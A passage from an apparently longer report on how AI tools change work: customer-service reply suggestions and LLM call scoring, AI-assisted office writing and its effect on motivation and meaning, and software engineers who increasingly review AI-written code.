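The tool used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The tool's developer trained the model further on past chats, together with data on whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. Chats by top-performing agents counted for more. The developer also trained the model to favour replies that showed empathy.

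If a customer tells Rhian that he can't log in, a tool like this might suggest a reply that offers help and asks whether caps lock is on. It might also link to a technical document. She can send the reply, rewrite it or ignore it, and the customer sees only what she sends. On topics with too little training data, the tool suggests nothing. Agents in the study followed only 38 per cent of the suggestions on average.

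### Large gains for novices and small losses at the top

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on 5,172 agents and 3 million chats. The company introduced the tool mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, and 1,636 agents received it. They got it at different times, largely because only two people gave the required training, so the researchers could compare agents who had the tool with similar agents who were still waiting. Suppose Rhian goes from 2.0 to 2.4 solved problems an hour after getting the tool, while waiting colleagues go from 2.0 to 2.1 over the same months. The tool's estimated effect is her gain minus theirs, or 0.3 problems an hour.

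That is also the average effect in the study, a gain of 15 per cent. (A 2023 working paper on the same rollout reported 14 per cent.) Managers chose who went to which training session, so they could have sent their best people first. But the result held up when the researchers used the date the first person in a team got access instead of each agent's own date.

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran a cleaner test for four weeks in early 2024. It randomly assigned a similar tool to about half of 5,940 new agents (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). The agents answered short chats about refunds, returns and late parcels, often several at once.

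| | American software company | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 15% more problems solved per hour | Problem identified 7.9% faster; chats 1.1% shorter |
| Customer ratings | No clear change | Up 0.04 points on a five-point scale |
| Whether the problem was solved | No clear change in the share solved | No change in customers returning within three days |
| Weakest fifth of agents | 36% more problems solved per hour | Ratings up 0.81 points |
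| Strongest fifth of agents | No clear gain in output; slightly lower quality | Ratings down 0.28 points; slightly more customers returning |

In both companies, the weakest agents gained most. At Alibaba, their gain was about 20 times the average effect, which is surprisingly large. Agents usually recover after a bad month, and this may explain part of the gain if the comparison did not fully account for that recovery.

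The best agents' losses at Alibaba have a plausible explanation. When these agents used the tool, they spent more time in other chats, so they answered the first customer more slowly, and more customers came back within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues consider this consistent with a disrupted routine but don't claim to have proved it.

Chats became faster and friendlier but did not solve more problems, because Alibaba did not change its rules about what an agent may offer. The suggestions left agents free to choose their words but gave them no more discretion over the outcome. A tool can help Rhian explain politely why she cannot refund a customer, but it does not let her refund him.

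### Learning from the tool

A tool that supplies the answers could deskill the people who use it. The American study offers some evidence against this from occasional system outages. During outages, agents who had usually followed the suggestions still finished chats faster than before they had the tool, and the improvement grew with the months they had used it. Agents who had mostly ignored the suggestions showed no such gain. The estimates are rough because outages were rare. They also compare agents with their own performance before the tool, so they cannot cover agents who have had it since their first day. Those agents might never learn to diagnose a difficult problem alone.

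With the tool, new agents did at least become productive faster, performing as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

### Customers, managers and staff turnover

Customers also treated the agents better, which matters in a job where people regularly swear at the staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a language model to rate the tone of customers' messages from −1 to 1, and the average rose by 0.18, about half a standard deviation. Requests to speak to a manager, which customers had made in about 6 per cent of chats, fell by almost a quarter.

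Among agents with less than six months' experience, the attrition rate fell by about 10 percentage points from a baseline of 25 per cent. This is the weakest of the main results, because an agent leaves only once, so the researchers could not compare the same person before and after getting the tool. The company may also have given the tool to people it expected to stay.

The study did not measure whether the work became more meaningful. Nobody asked the agents whether they felt proud of it, used their abilities or considered the replies their own. Lower turnover could reflect better work, but it could also reflect higher bonuses or less shouting. The tone of the agents' messages hardly changed, but this is weak evidence about their feelings because writing cheerfully is part of the job.

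In their chats, weaker agents began to write more like strong ones. The similarity between the two groups rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical content. Some agents may find this satisfying because they are getting better at their job, while others may feel that they are reading out somebody else's lines.

### Who gains from the best agents' habits

Gareth, the best agent on Rhian's team, has spent six years learning which question to ask first. The company trains the tool on his chats, and a newcomer soon asks the same question. The newcomer works faster, customers wait less and the company gets more work for each hour it pays for. Gareth gains very little, since the tool mostly suggests what he would have written anyway.

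His pay may even suffer. Managers at the American company estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 per cent of a typical agent's take-home pay. They thought the tool had probably raised bonuses, but warned that companies commonly raise targets when too many agents reach them. If that happens to Rhian's team, the newcomers will lose their extra bonus, and Gareth will have helped raise his own target. The researchers had no data on individual pay, so they could not check who ended up earning more.

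They suggest that companies may need to reward people for helping to train AI. This would be fair, and it might also encourage top agents to keep working out their own answers. Those agents followed more of the tool's suggestions over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If Gareth stops coming up with better answers, the next version of the tool will have fewer good answers to train on.

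### How software scores a phone call

In the afternoon, other software evaluates Rhian after she hangs up. It transcribes the recording, and a language model then answers questions from a scoring form, such as whether the agent greeted the customer or acknowledged the concern (*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, 2026). The software combines the answers using weights the employer chose. According to Voxjar, which sells such software, some failures reduce the whole score to zero, whatever the weights.

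Here is an invented form for one of Rhian's calls:

| Question | Points available | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent greet the customer? | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| Did she acknowledge the problem? | 20 | No | 0 |
| Did she find the cause? | 40 | Yes | 40 |
| Did she explain what happens next? | 30 | Yes | 30 |
| Did she check the customer's identity? | Zero for the whole call if not | Yes | – |

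She scores 80. She did apologise for the broken connection, but the customer was talking over her and the transcript missed it. If the transcript had missed the identity check instead, she would have scored 0 for the same call.

Low scores then go to human reviewers, who can override a score and correct the form. A manager may use the results for coaching, pay or discipline. Voxjar warns that the review stage often fails without anyone noticing. Its example is a system that flags 600 calls a month for a team that can review only 40. Nobody reviews the other 560, but their scores may still count towards a worker's average.

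Besides transcription errors, AI scoring carries a risk of bias. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* gives an example in which the same conversation received the opposite verdict after researchers changed only the agent's name, from a woman's to a man's. A single example doesn't show how often this happens, but an employer can easily remove names from transcripts before scoring them, much as Jobindex hides names from its recruiters.

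### Why employers want to score every call

Employers' best argument for AI scoring is that human review was unfair too. The consultancy McKinsey describes a Peruvian call centre with more than 600,000 calls a month, where analysts could review fewer than 1 per cent.

Scoring every call removes the risk that a worker is judged on an unlucky sample. Suppose Rhian takes 500 calls a month, 10 per cent of them go badly, and her supervisor listens to five at random. In about one month in twelve, at least two of the five will be bad, and she will appear to fail at least 40 per cent of her customers.

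It does not correct errors that always run in the same direction. If the software misunderstands Rhian's accent in one call in twenty, it will mark down about 25 of her calls every month. A program can be consistent and still treat one group of agents worse than another, though sellers such as Webex promise more consistency and less bias in *Building Trust in AI Agents*.

AI evaluation can also help agents get better at their work, at least when the employer uses it to train them. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025) studied a financial services company that used AI feedback on agents' performance to guide their training, and introduced it in stages. Calls became 10 per cent shorter and customers slightly more satisfied. Newer agents put customers on hold for less time, while experienced agents improved more in how they communicated.

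### What agents say about being scored

In Britain, employers also use these scores to set pay. For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 call-centre workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives at eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3 per cent of the agents had their voices constantly recorded. This typically included sentiment analysis, which automatically rates how positive or negative a conversation is. The representatives said these ratings can affect variable pay by up to 40 per cent. If Rhian's variable pay is normally £300 a month, up to £120 of it could depend on them.

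Some workers reported that their scores had fallen after the software arrived and that nobody could explain why. Managers and suppliers typically assured them that the software analyses only the technical content of a call. Many representatives doubted this and suspected that it penalises certain accents or puts neurodiverse staff at a disadvantage. They had not tested these suspicions, and union representatives probably hear more from dissatisfied colleagues than from satisfied ones. But many managers did not understand the scoring well either, so they were in no position to settle the matter. (EU law bans software that infers an agent's emotions from her voice, but Britain has no law specifically on AI.)

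At some of the centres, agents can ask a manager to review a call that scored badly. Pannini and Benassi found that agents felt less negative about the software where they could challenge a score more easily and a manager could correct it. This fits the experiment in which jobseekers valued being able to appeal. However, many employers consulted their staff only after deciding to adopt the system.

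A recent British case shows why having every call scored feels different from an occasional check. Bot Mutiny's *Co-op Legal Services Uses an OpenAI Model to Score Probate Calls* (2026) summarises a Guardian report on a firm whose staff advise people about wills and estates, often shortly after a death. The software assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and sends pass and fail results to managers, partly to find ways of increasing sales. One worker called it "different from occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes". The Co-op replied that the AI is only a support tool and does not make decisions. Even if that is true, agents will probably adapt to what it scores, as Amazon's workers do to the scanner. Scoring that rewards sales could make an agent less patient with a grieving customer who only wants to talk.

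### Monitoring and strain across Europe

Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) puts these complaints in a wider context, using the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey to cover employees in all sectors.

The agency looked at how software was used to allocate tasks, set working hours and monitor performance. Monitoring had the most consistent link with poor health and well-being. Eurofound defines job strain as demands that exceed a worker's resources, such as autonomy and support. People who had both job strain and software monitoring reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement than the separate effects of strain and monitoring would predict. The extra effect was small. Task allocation had no such extra effect, so the findings are not evidence against every kind of algorithmic management.

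Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used a different survey of workers in all 27 EU countries and also found that algorithmic management goes together with less autonomy, fewer chances to take a break and more stress. The links to less discretion and more intense work were strongest where software directed how people did their tasks or how fast.

Both studies compare different people at one time, so they too show only an association. Call centres were also stressful and closely supervised long before AI. A better test would copy the design of the suggestion study. A company could introduce scoring team by team while researchers ask everyone about strain before and after. For now, the evidence that suggestion tools raise output is much stronger than the evidence that scoring harms health.

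### Who may ignore the system

Rhian's two tools may even run on the same language model. The main difference is in who can disregard what they produce.

| | Suggestion tool | Automatic scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ignore the output | Rhian | Her manager |
| When someone can correct a mistake | Before the customer sees it | After it has lowered her score |
| Discretion | She chooses her own words | She can, but may lose points for it |
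| Feedback | A possible better answer while she still needs it | A judgement afterwards, useful only if she knows the reasons |
| Fairness | Weaker agents gain most | Everyone faces the same form, including its errors |

The job characteristics formula counts only feedback from the work itself, such as hearing that a customer's connection works again. A score of 72 with no explanation does not count, and it may lead Rhian to distrust her own judgement about a call that went well.

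Employers can also combine the two tools. CX Today's *The Algorithm Never Blinks* describes software that coaches agents during a call, records when they depart from the suggested wording, and produces data that can influence pay or discipline. Rhian could still dismiss the suggestion, but doing so might reduce her pay. An employer could easily switch to such a system, because a supplier that knows agents follow 38 per cent of suggestions is already recording what each agent does. An employer that wants to keep a suggestion tool assistive should promise not to use this record to evaluate anyone.

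### Whether AI replaces the agents

With the gain found in the American study, the company could handle the same number of problems in about 12 per cent fewer hours. Whether it would employ fewer people depends partly on whether customers ask for more help once the service improves. The study was not designed to answer this, and today's models can handle many conversations that GPT-3 could not.

So far the job cuts seem limited. Gibson (2026), in *AI's effect on customer service headcount*, reports a survey of 275 customer service leaders by the research company Gartner. Only 21 per cent said their organisation had cut human agents because of AI, and those cuts averaged 16.7 per cent. If the others made no such cuts, the average across all the organisations is about 3.5 per cent. This average gives each organisation equal weight regardless of size, so it isn't an estimate of the share of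 jobs lost.

Call centres can also shrink without dismissing anyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that about 60 per cent of agents leave each year. At that rate, a centre that stopped hiring would lose a sixth of its staff in just over three months. Rhian and Gareth might keep their jobs, but the newcomers who benefit most from a suggestion tool would not be hired.

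## Office and writing tasks: whether AI takes the work people value

Rhian's suggestion tool supplied polite sentences that few agents in that job would have considered their own. Writing is much more central to the work of many office workers, and AI can now do a large part of it. Whether this improves their work depends on which parts they wanted to keep doing themselves.

Clara, an invented communications officer at a water company in Ghent, works 40 hours a week. She likes the 12 hours she spends on feature articles about the people who run the pumps and laboratories. Minutes and formatting take another 10 hours, routine enquiries from the public 10, and meetings 8. If AI saves her six hours a week, her job could change in quite different ways:

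| What AI takes over | What she does with the six hours | Time spent on features |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 12 of 40 hours (30%) |
| Minutes and formatting | More features | 18 of 40 hours (45%) |
| Minutes and formatting | Goes home earlier | 12 of 34 hours (35%) |
| Minutes and formatting | More enquiries | 12 of 40 hours (30%) |
| Drafting the features | More enquiries | 6 of 40 hours (15%) |

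An employer that measures only hours saved would report the same success in the last four rows. But in the bottom row, Clara has lost half of the work she likes and may spend the rest of it correcting drafts.

### Which tasks AI could take over

Some people hope office AI will do the drudgery and leave them the interesting work. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, checked this against workers' views of their own tasks. They recruited 202 American workers online and kept 171 tasks, from 22 occupations, that at least three of the workers knew very well. The workers rated each task on 33 characteristics, such as whether it exists only to satisfy bureaucracy, how much freedom it allows and whether it makes them happy.

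Because 171 tasks cover only a small part of the economy, the researchers also had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, play the role of a worker and rate 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations. They then compared computer-based tasks that are "exposed" to AI, meaning AI could plausibly do them or speed them up substantially, with those that are not. They used a patent-based index to judge exposure.

Tasks more exposed to AI scored higher on novelty and creativity, happiness, and freedom in how to do the work. Less exposed tasks scored higher on emotional awareness, meeting people in person, building relationships and social connection. For example, an art director's first layout is much more exposed than a counsellor's talk with a troubled student. Clara's interview with a pump operator would probably be less exposed than the article she writes afterwards.

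This result is worrying, but it relies heavily on the model's ratings. When Ranjit and colleagues repeated the analysis with human ratings alone, six of the seven differences remained, all but the one for creativity. The evidence that AI threatens tasks people enjoy and feel free doing is therefore stronger than the evidence that it threatens creative tasks.

The differences can also be small. The researchers counted any difference above 0.1 points on a five-point scale, while GPT-4o's rating of a task differed from the human ratings by about 1.1 points on average. The human raters disagreed with each other almost as much. Random errors of that size largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a bias shared across tasks would not. For instance, GPT-4o might rate tasks as fun just because they sound creative. The researchers did find its ratings more optimistic than people's in some sectors.

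Exposure to AI does not mean that anyone has lost a task. Patents show what inventors hope to sell, and employers may not buy it. Someone who enjoys analysing data may enjoy it more when software cleans the data first.

The study also asked 197 people in technical jobs, whom it calls developers, how they would design AI for the same tasks. The two groups disagreed most over whether AI should be straightforward, as workers wanted, or polite, as developers wanted. The gap averaged 1.6 points in the 16 sectors where the difference was clear. Developers also leaned towards stricter systems, while workers, especially in education and social services, wanted more tolerant ones. The developers were mostly software, data and IT engineers who used AI every week, so they may not think like the people who design the products Clara uses.

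### Working with AI and then without it

Finding out how people feel after using AI takes an experiment, because ratings of tasks don't show it. Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with more than 3,500 participants in total and published them in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. They describe the results in *Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*, an article republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership.

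*AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes a study in which participants did office tasks such as writing a Facebook post, drafting an email, brainstorming or reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some participants used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a different one alone, while others did both without help.

AI improved the first piece of work on the measures the researchers used. Performance reviews became longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone, and emails became warmer. But when participants who had used AI moved on to a task without it, their intrinsic motivation (wanting to do something for its own sake) fell by 11 per cent on average, equivalent to a drop from 5 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale, and their boredom rose by 20 per cent. Motivation and boredom stayed roughly the same among people who worked without AI throughout.

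Wu and colleagues think a loss of control partly explains why motivation fell on the second task, since people felt less in charge of the work while they used AI. However, their sense of control had returned by then. A simpler explanation is that writing without AI feels slow after ChatGPT has written an email in seconds. If so, people who use AI for everything would rarely notice the drop in motivation, though they might still miss the work.

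The researchers advise employers to schedule demanding solo work first and AI-assisted work later in the day. This is a reasonable inference from the results, but the experiments compared people working with and without AI and did not test different daily schedules.

### Copying, collaborating and approving

How people use the AI also matters. In an experiment described in Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, Yidan Yin and colleagues gave about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management a writing task suited to their occupation. One group wrote alone, one developed its own ideas with AI, and one copied and pasted the AI's answer. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

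Copying the AI's text reduced people's sense that the writing was theirs by nearly 20 per cent. It also reduced the meaning they saw in the work, and their confidence that they could do it unaided, by nearly 10 per cent. People who collaborated with the AI scored about the same as those who wrote alone. Similarly, employees in other studies summarised in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* found their work more satisfying and meaningful when they treated AI as a teammate, took part in decisions and remained accountable for the results.

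The people who copied also enjoyed the first task more and were happier with the result, by up to 29 per cent. But on the second task, they were 21 per cent less satisfied with what they had written than people who had worked by hand from the start. Their confidence and sense of meaning also stayed low for the rest of the experiment, which took only 20 to 30 minutes in total.

*If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?* reports another experiment, in which 225 students did a creative writing task. Those who used ChatGPT produced more creative work with less effort but enjoyed the task less. The two studies differ in several ways, but one plausible reason for the different results is the task, since most people are glad to be spared writing a staff memo but fewer want to be spared a story they were looking forward to writing.

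Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, compared three ways of dividing writing work between people and AI. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone one day and another with ChatGPT the next. On the second day, one randomly chosen group could only approve or reject what the AI produced, from the first idea to the final edit. Another group came up with the idea and the outline and left the drafting and editing to the AI. The third worked with the AI at every stage.

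The group that approved everything finished in about the same time as the other two. All three were roughly a third faster than the day before, although practice may account for some of that. Readers' quality ratings of the approvers' stories fell by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, relative to ratings for the group that collaborated throughout. The approvers' stories also resembled each other more.

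The approvers were less satisfied with the process on the second day than the other groups were, and they expressed less pride in their stories. One felt "super removed from the content of the story". Their rating of the process's flexibility fell from 5.1 to 4.3 out of 7, but this evidence is weaker because the groups' changes from the first day to the second did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The rules were also stricter than most employers would set, because the approvers were not supposed to contribute any ideas.

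The experiment suggests that Clara's employer should let her choose the story and its angle, even if AI then writes the draft. Doing so took the students no extra time. But they used ChatGPT 3.5, and today's models write far better. If articles that Clara merely approves soon become as good as those based on her ideas, the company will no longer have quality as a reason to leave the ideas to her. The main reason left would be her own satisfaction. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the difference in satisfaction to last longer than the gap in quality, because it comes from people's wish to use their own judgement.

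All these experiments are limited by their setting. Participants wrote for researchers or course credit, so no subordinate was waiting for the performance review and no colleague praised it. In a job, people switch between AI and solo work many times a day and may get used to it, so the effects could fade. They could also build up over months as people lose confidence in skills they no longer practise. A half-hour session is too short to show which happens.

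### What people in real jobs report

Surveys of people who use AI in their jobs are generally more positive. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) reports repeated surveys in one organisation, with a sample drawn from 550 employees who had licences for Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Scientists were sceptical at first but increasingly found that it made them more productive and eased their workload. Administrative staff liked it from the start, and their views changed less. The changes were small to moderate. A lighter workload is a benefit, but it is weak evidence about whether the remaining work is worth doing.

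The polling company Gallup has similar findings for the United States. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent AI users spend less time searching for information and writing, while most see no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort their work takes. Spending less time writing would suit someone who finds it a chore, but it might be a problem for Clara.

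In another Gallup report, employees who use AI say it makes them faster and more creative. But Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, notes that these users were more likely to have good jobs already. Comparing them with everyone else therefore makes AI look better than it is. Even without an AI assistant, a lawyer with interesting cases and a decent salary would probably be more satisfied than a filing clerk.

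The wider public is gloomier and fears that AI will make work less meaningful, according to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a survey of US adults published in October. These fears don't reliably predict what happens in a particular office, but they may affect how staff react to a new tool. No field experiment has yet given AI to a random selection of office workers and asked them, along with those who didn't get it, what their work means to them a year later.

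### Robots and the people who control them

The best long-run data on technology and meaning at work come from research on an older technology, industrial robots. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023; published in *Research Policy* in 2024) combines surveys of workers from 2010, 2015 and 2021 with figures on robots in 14 industries and 20 European countries. To separate the effect of robots from other changes in an industry, the study uses instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies only on the part of the growth in robots that outside factors can explain.

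Doubling the number of robots per worker lowers the meaning people find in their work by an estimated 0.9 per cent and their autonomy by 1 per cent. These effects are small, but some industries have added many robots. In 2020, carmakers had 629 robots per 10,000 workers, while food and drink companies had 74. If food and drink companies matched carmakers, the estimated loss would be 6.8 per cent for meaning and 7.5 per cent for autonomy. On the scale used, which has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a 6.8 per cent loss is about 3.4 points, or a third of a standard deviation.

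Only people with repetitive tasks lost autonomy, and they may have to keep pace with a robot beside them. People in the same industries who worked with computers, and so probably programmed or supervised the machines, did not. Yet the loss of meaning was similar whatever people's tasks, skills or education. Control over a machine seems to protect autonomy without making the work feel more worthwhile. Similarly, Jonas could gain the power to reject every AI draft and still see only the last step of each claim.

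Brookings' *Robots make your work less meaningful* leaves open whether its findings apply to generative AI, which affects more skilled workers. A robot that lifts car doors does very different work from a chatbot that drafts an article. The study is most useful as a warning against judging a technology only by jobs and wages, since people can keep both and still find their work less meaningful.

### What fills the time saved

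In Clara's table, the six free hours matter as much as the task that AI takes over. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of workers, found no relationship between the time people saved with AI and how much more they produced, although the estimate is imprecise. The researchers suggest that people used the time for leisure and more fulfilling work. This is good news for employees, but an employer who bought the software to increase output may see it differently, and may raise targets once the spare time becomes visible.

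In Ghosh and colleagues' interviews about imagined future AI, most of the IT workers expected to work fewer hours, but one expected to spend the same hours on newly added tasks. Another predicted that "when everyone's productivity is boosted, it will change the expectations".

The literature review *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation* describes the same two possibilities. AI can free time for creative thinking, or it can lead employers to expect more output and faster revisions. An employer could settle much of this in advance, for example by agreeing that Clara will spend half of any time saved on features. Without an agreement, the time will probably go to whatever is most urgent, such as answering questions about water bills.

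### Who chooses, and who gets the credit

If people enjoy different tasks, the obvious solution is to let them decide what to hand over. Clara's colleague Bram might love writing well-organised minutes and dread writing features. According to the same review, workers with discretion over AI may rearrange their jobs to do more of what they find meaningful, whereas workers in rigid systems tend to do what the system prescribes. Ranjit and colleagues suggest simple ways to build such choices into software. A program could leave the page empty until the worker has sketched an idea, or offer a tick box for "I want to do this part myself".

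They also point out that managers, suppliers and technical teams usually decide which tasks to expose to AI, often before the staff have any say. The tick box won't help Clara much if her manager expects eight articles a month and she can write only four herself. Programmers face the same difficulty when their employer sets deadlines assuming that AI writes the code.

Using AI can turn out badly even for people who choose it freely. The professionals who copied and pasted enjoyed it at first, and the drawback appeared only when they had to write for themselves again. Someone who is tired on a Thursday afternoon may reasonably choose the easy way each time, then regret those choices together a year later. Yin warns, in the Penn State account, that employers who simply tell staff to use AI to produce as much as possible may push them towards this kind of use. Clara might do better to decide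 once, at a calm moment, which tasks she will keep doing herself.

Employers can also easily overlook a loss of credit, because it doesn't reduce anyone's working hours. In Ghosh and colleagues' interviews, half of the eight healthcare workers, all of them doctors, expected less recognition if AI helped with diagnosis. One explained that doctors earn respect by remembering small details about a patient that others have missed. If AI reminds every doctor of the same details, the patient benefits, but that doctor no longer stands out. An IT worker worried that colleagues might stop coming to him and "simply go to the AI".

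The interviews are weaker evidence of a general loss of standing than their summary suggests, because Ghosh and colleagues recorded a decline whenever opinions were split between "no change" and "worse". They therefore list social image as declining for IT and healthcare workers, although five of the eight IT workers and six of the eight doctors expected no change. One IT worker compared AI to laptops, which once made people look as if they were getting help but now go unnoticed. The embarrassment of using AI may well fade in the same way, but the doctor's problem would remain because it comes from everybody having the same help.

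Ranjit and colleagues recommend that software keep a simple revision history to make people's contributions visible. Clara could use it to show that the idea, the interview and the best paragraph were hers. Like the record that Rhian's suggestion tool keeps, it could also help her manager evaluate her, so she should find out who can see it before she relies on it.

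## Software engineering: when the job becomes checking AI

Unlike Clara, who still writes much of her own copy, many software engineers no longer write most of their code. AI agents write it, carrying out a task over many steps without waiting for instructions at each one. The engineers decide what to ask for and whether to accept the result. Human oversight has become a large part of their job, whereas it is a side duty for a store manager with a rota program.

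### From request to release

Yusuf is a fictional engineer at a company in Rotterdam that makes appointment software for dentists. A customer wants patients to be able to move their own appointments online. Yusuf's work on this request goes roughly like this:

1. *Specify.* He describes what the feature must do. Patients may move an appointment up to 24 hours beforehand, and only to a free slot of the same length.
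2. *Delegate.* An agent searches the existing code, writes the new part and submits it as a "pull request", a proposed change that others can examine before it goes into the product.
3. *Review.* A second AI program comments on the change, and then Yusuf reads it. He notices that the code gives up the patient's old slot before it has secured the new one. If two patients pick the same slot at the same moment, one of them could end up with no appointment at all. He sends it back.
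4. *Test.* Automated tests run the corrected version through a list of cases.
5. *Merge.* Yusuf adds the change to the main version of the software, and dentists get it with the next release.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) distinguish three generations of coding tools. The first, from 2022, suggested code as the developer typed. The second consists of agents that write and edit code alongside the developer, and the third of agents that work alone until they have finished. With each generation, developers see the code later, when more of it is already written.

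Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, relies on AI to write its code more than most companies do. In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, it reported that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The engineers increasingly "direct and review" Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. Anthropic did not define a contribution, and the increase in code does not mean an equal increase in useful software, since an agent can easily write a long program where a short one would do.

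### More code, and a queue for reviewers

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI within a year, measured in merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces. The share of reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, did not rise.

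AI may not explain the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and found that output rose about 1.5-fold. It rose far more among heavy users and not at all among light users.

Meanwhile, the company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Applying the study's percentages to a starting point of 100 pull requests gives roughly this picture:

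| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests, but silent approvals nearly tripled and the number of pull requests that no human looked at rose ninefold. Some of the silent approvals probably followed a careful reading and others were rubber-stamped. AI reviewers did much of the reviewing that people did not, and the share of pull requests they covered grew from about 19 to 84 per cent.

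The flat revert rate is encouraging, but it only counts mistakes that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the change. If Yusuf had missed the appointment bug, it might have annoyed a few patients a month for a year before anyone traced it. The study by He and colleagues also found no clear sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written changes, though they accept that they could have missed slower damage.

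The same bottleneck seems to exist well beyond this company. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools recorded 180 per cent more commits (saved bundles of changes), but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases. The researchers attribute the shrinking gain to the human work that remains between writing code and publishing it.

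They estimate the "elasticity of substitution" between AI output and human effort at 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other, and a value near zero means that they go together like left and right shoes. In a simplified version with one stage, where code (C) and human review (H) count equally and both start at 1, the formula is:

output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

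The exponent is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If code rises to 2.8 and review stays at 1, output is only 1.24, and even unlimited code would raise it no further than 1.26. If the company also doubles its review capacity, output reaches 2.27. An employer in this position would gain much more from extra reviewers than from a faster agent.

Counting releases can understate growth in output, because a company that publishes a new version every month can put three times as much into each one without changing the count. But Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. They found more new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after launch.

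Employers still gain a good deal. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers produced more new features and bug fixes. By April 2026 it was spending about $856 a month per developer on its main coding tool, which is small compared with an engineer's salary. Part of the gain may have come from engineers working more in the evenings, since the share of activity outside working hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent.

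### What Anthropic's engineers told their employer

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about working with Claude and interviewed 53 of them. More than half of those surveyed said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Claude was much less capable then. The employees may also have held back some complaints, because they were talking to their employer about its main product and their answers were not anonymous.

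They disagreed about whether they missed writing code. One had been programming for 25 years and called feeling competent at it "a core part of my professional satisfaction". Another had expected to be bored or scared, but realised that he enjoyed the result, not the writing. When designers were surprised by an interface a colleague had built, he told them that Claude had done it and "I just prompted it". The interface was better than he could have made himself, but he did not feel he could take the credit, which is a good example of what Danaher and Nyholm call an achievement gap.

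On average, 44 per cent of the work people did with Claude was work they would not have enjoyed doing themselves. Some people deliberately kept the exciting tasks for themselves. Doing so is harder at a company where Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code, unless the part they find exciting is deciding what to build.

Many engineers said they were learning to work in areas they would once have avoided, such as databases or visual design. Some also worried that they were learning less deeply. An engineer who hunts for a bug by hand learns how the whole system works by reading a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant to the bug. She doesn't read that code when Claude goes straight to the problem.

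Mentoring changed too, because people now took most of their questions to Claude first. About half reported no change in how they collaborated. One senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came to him less often, though he admitted that they got better answers and learned faster.

Anthropic has since surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, not all of them engineers. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, 33 per cent think AI could do between 30 and 60 per cent of their tasks, and another 18 per cent think it could do more. The headline is too strong, because many in the first group may have had a third of their work in mind. The figures also cover work people believe they *could* hand over, which may include the parts they like best.

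### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Some of Anthropic's engineers worried more about oversight than about their careers. They need coding skills to check Claude's work, but they may lose those skills by letting Claude write the code. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who run industrial plants from a control room.

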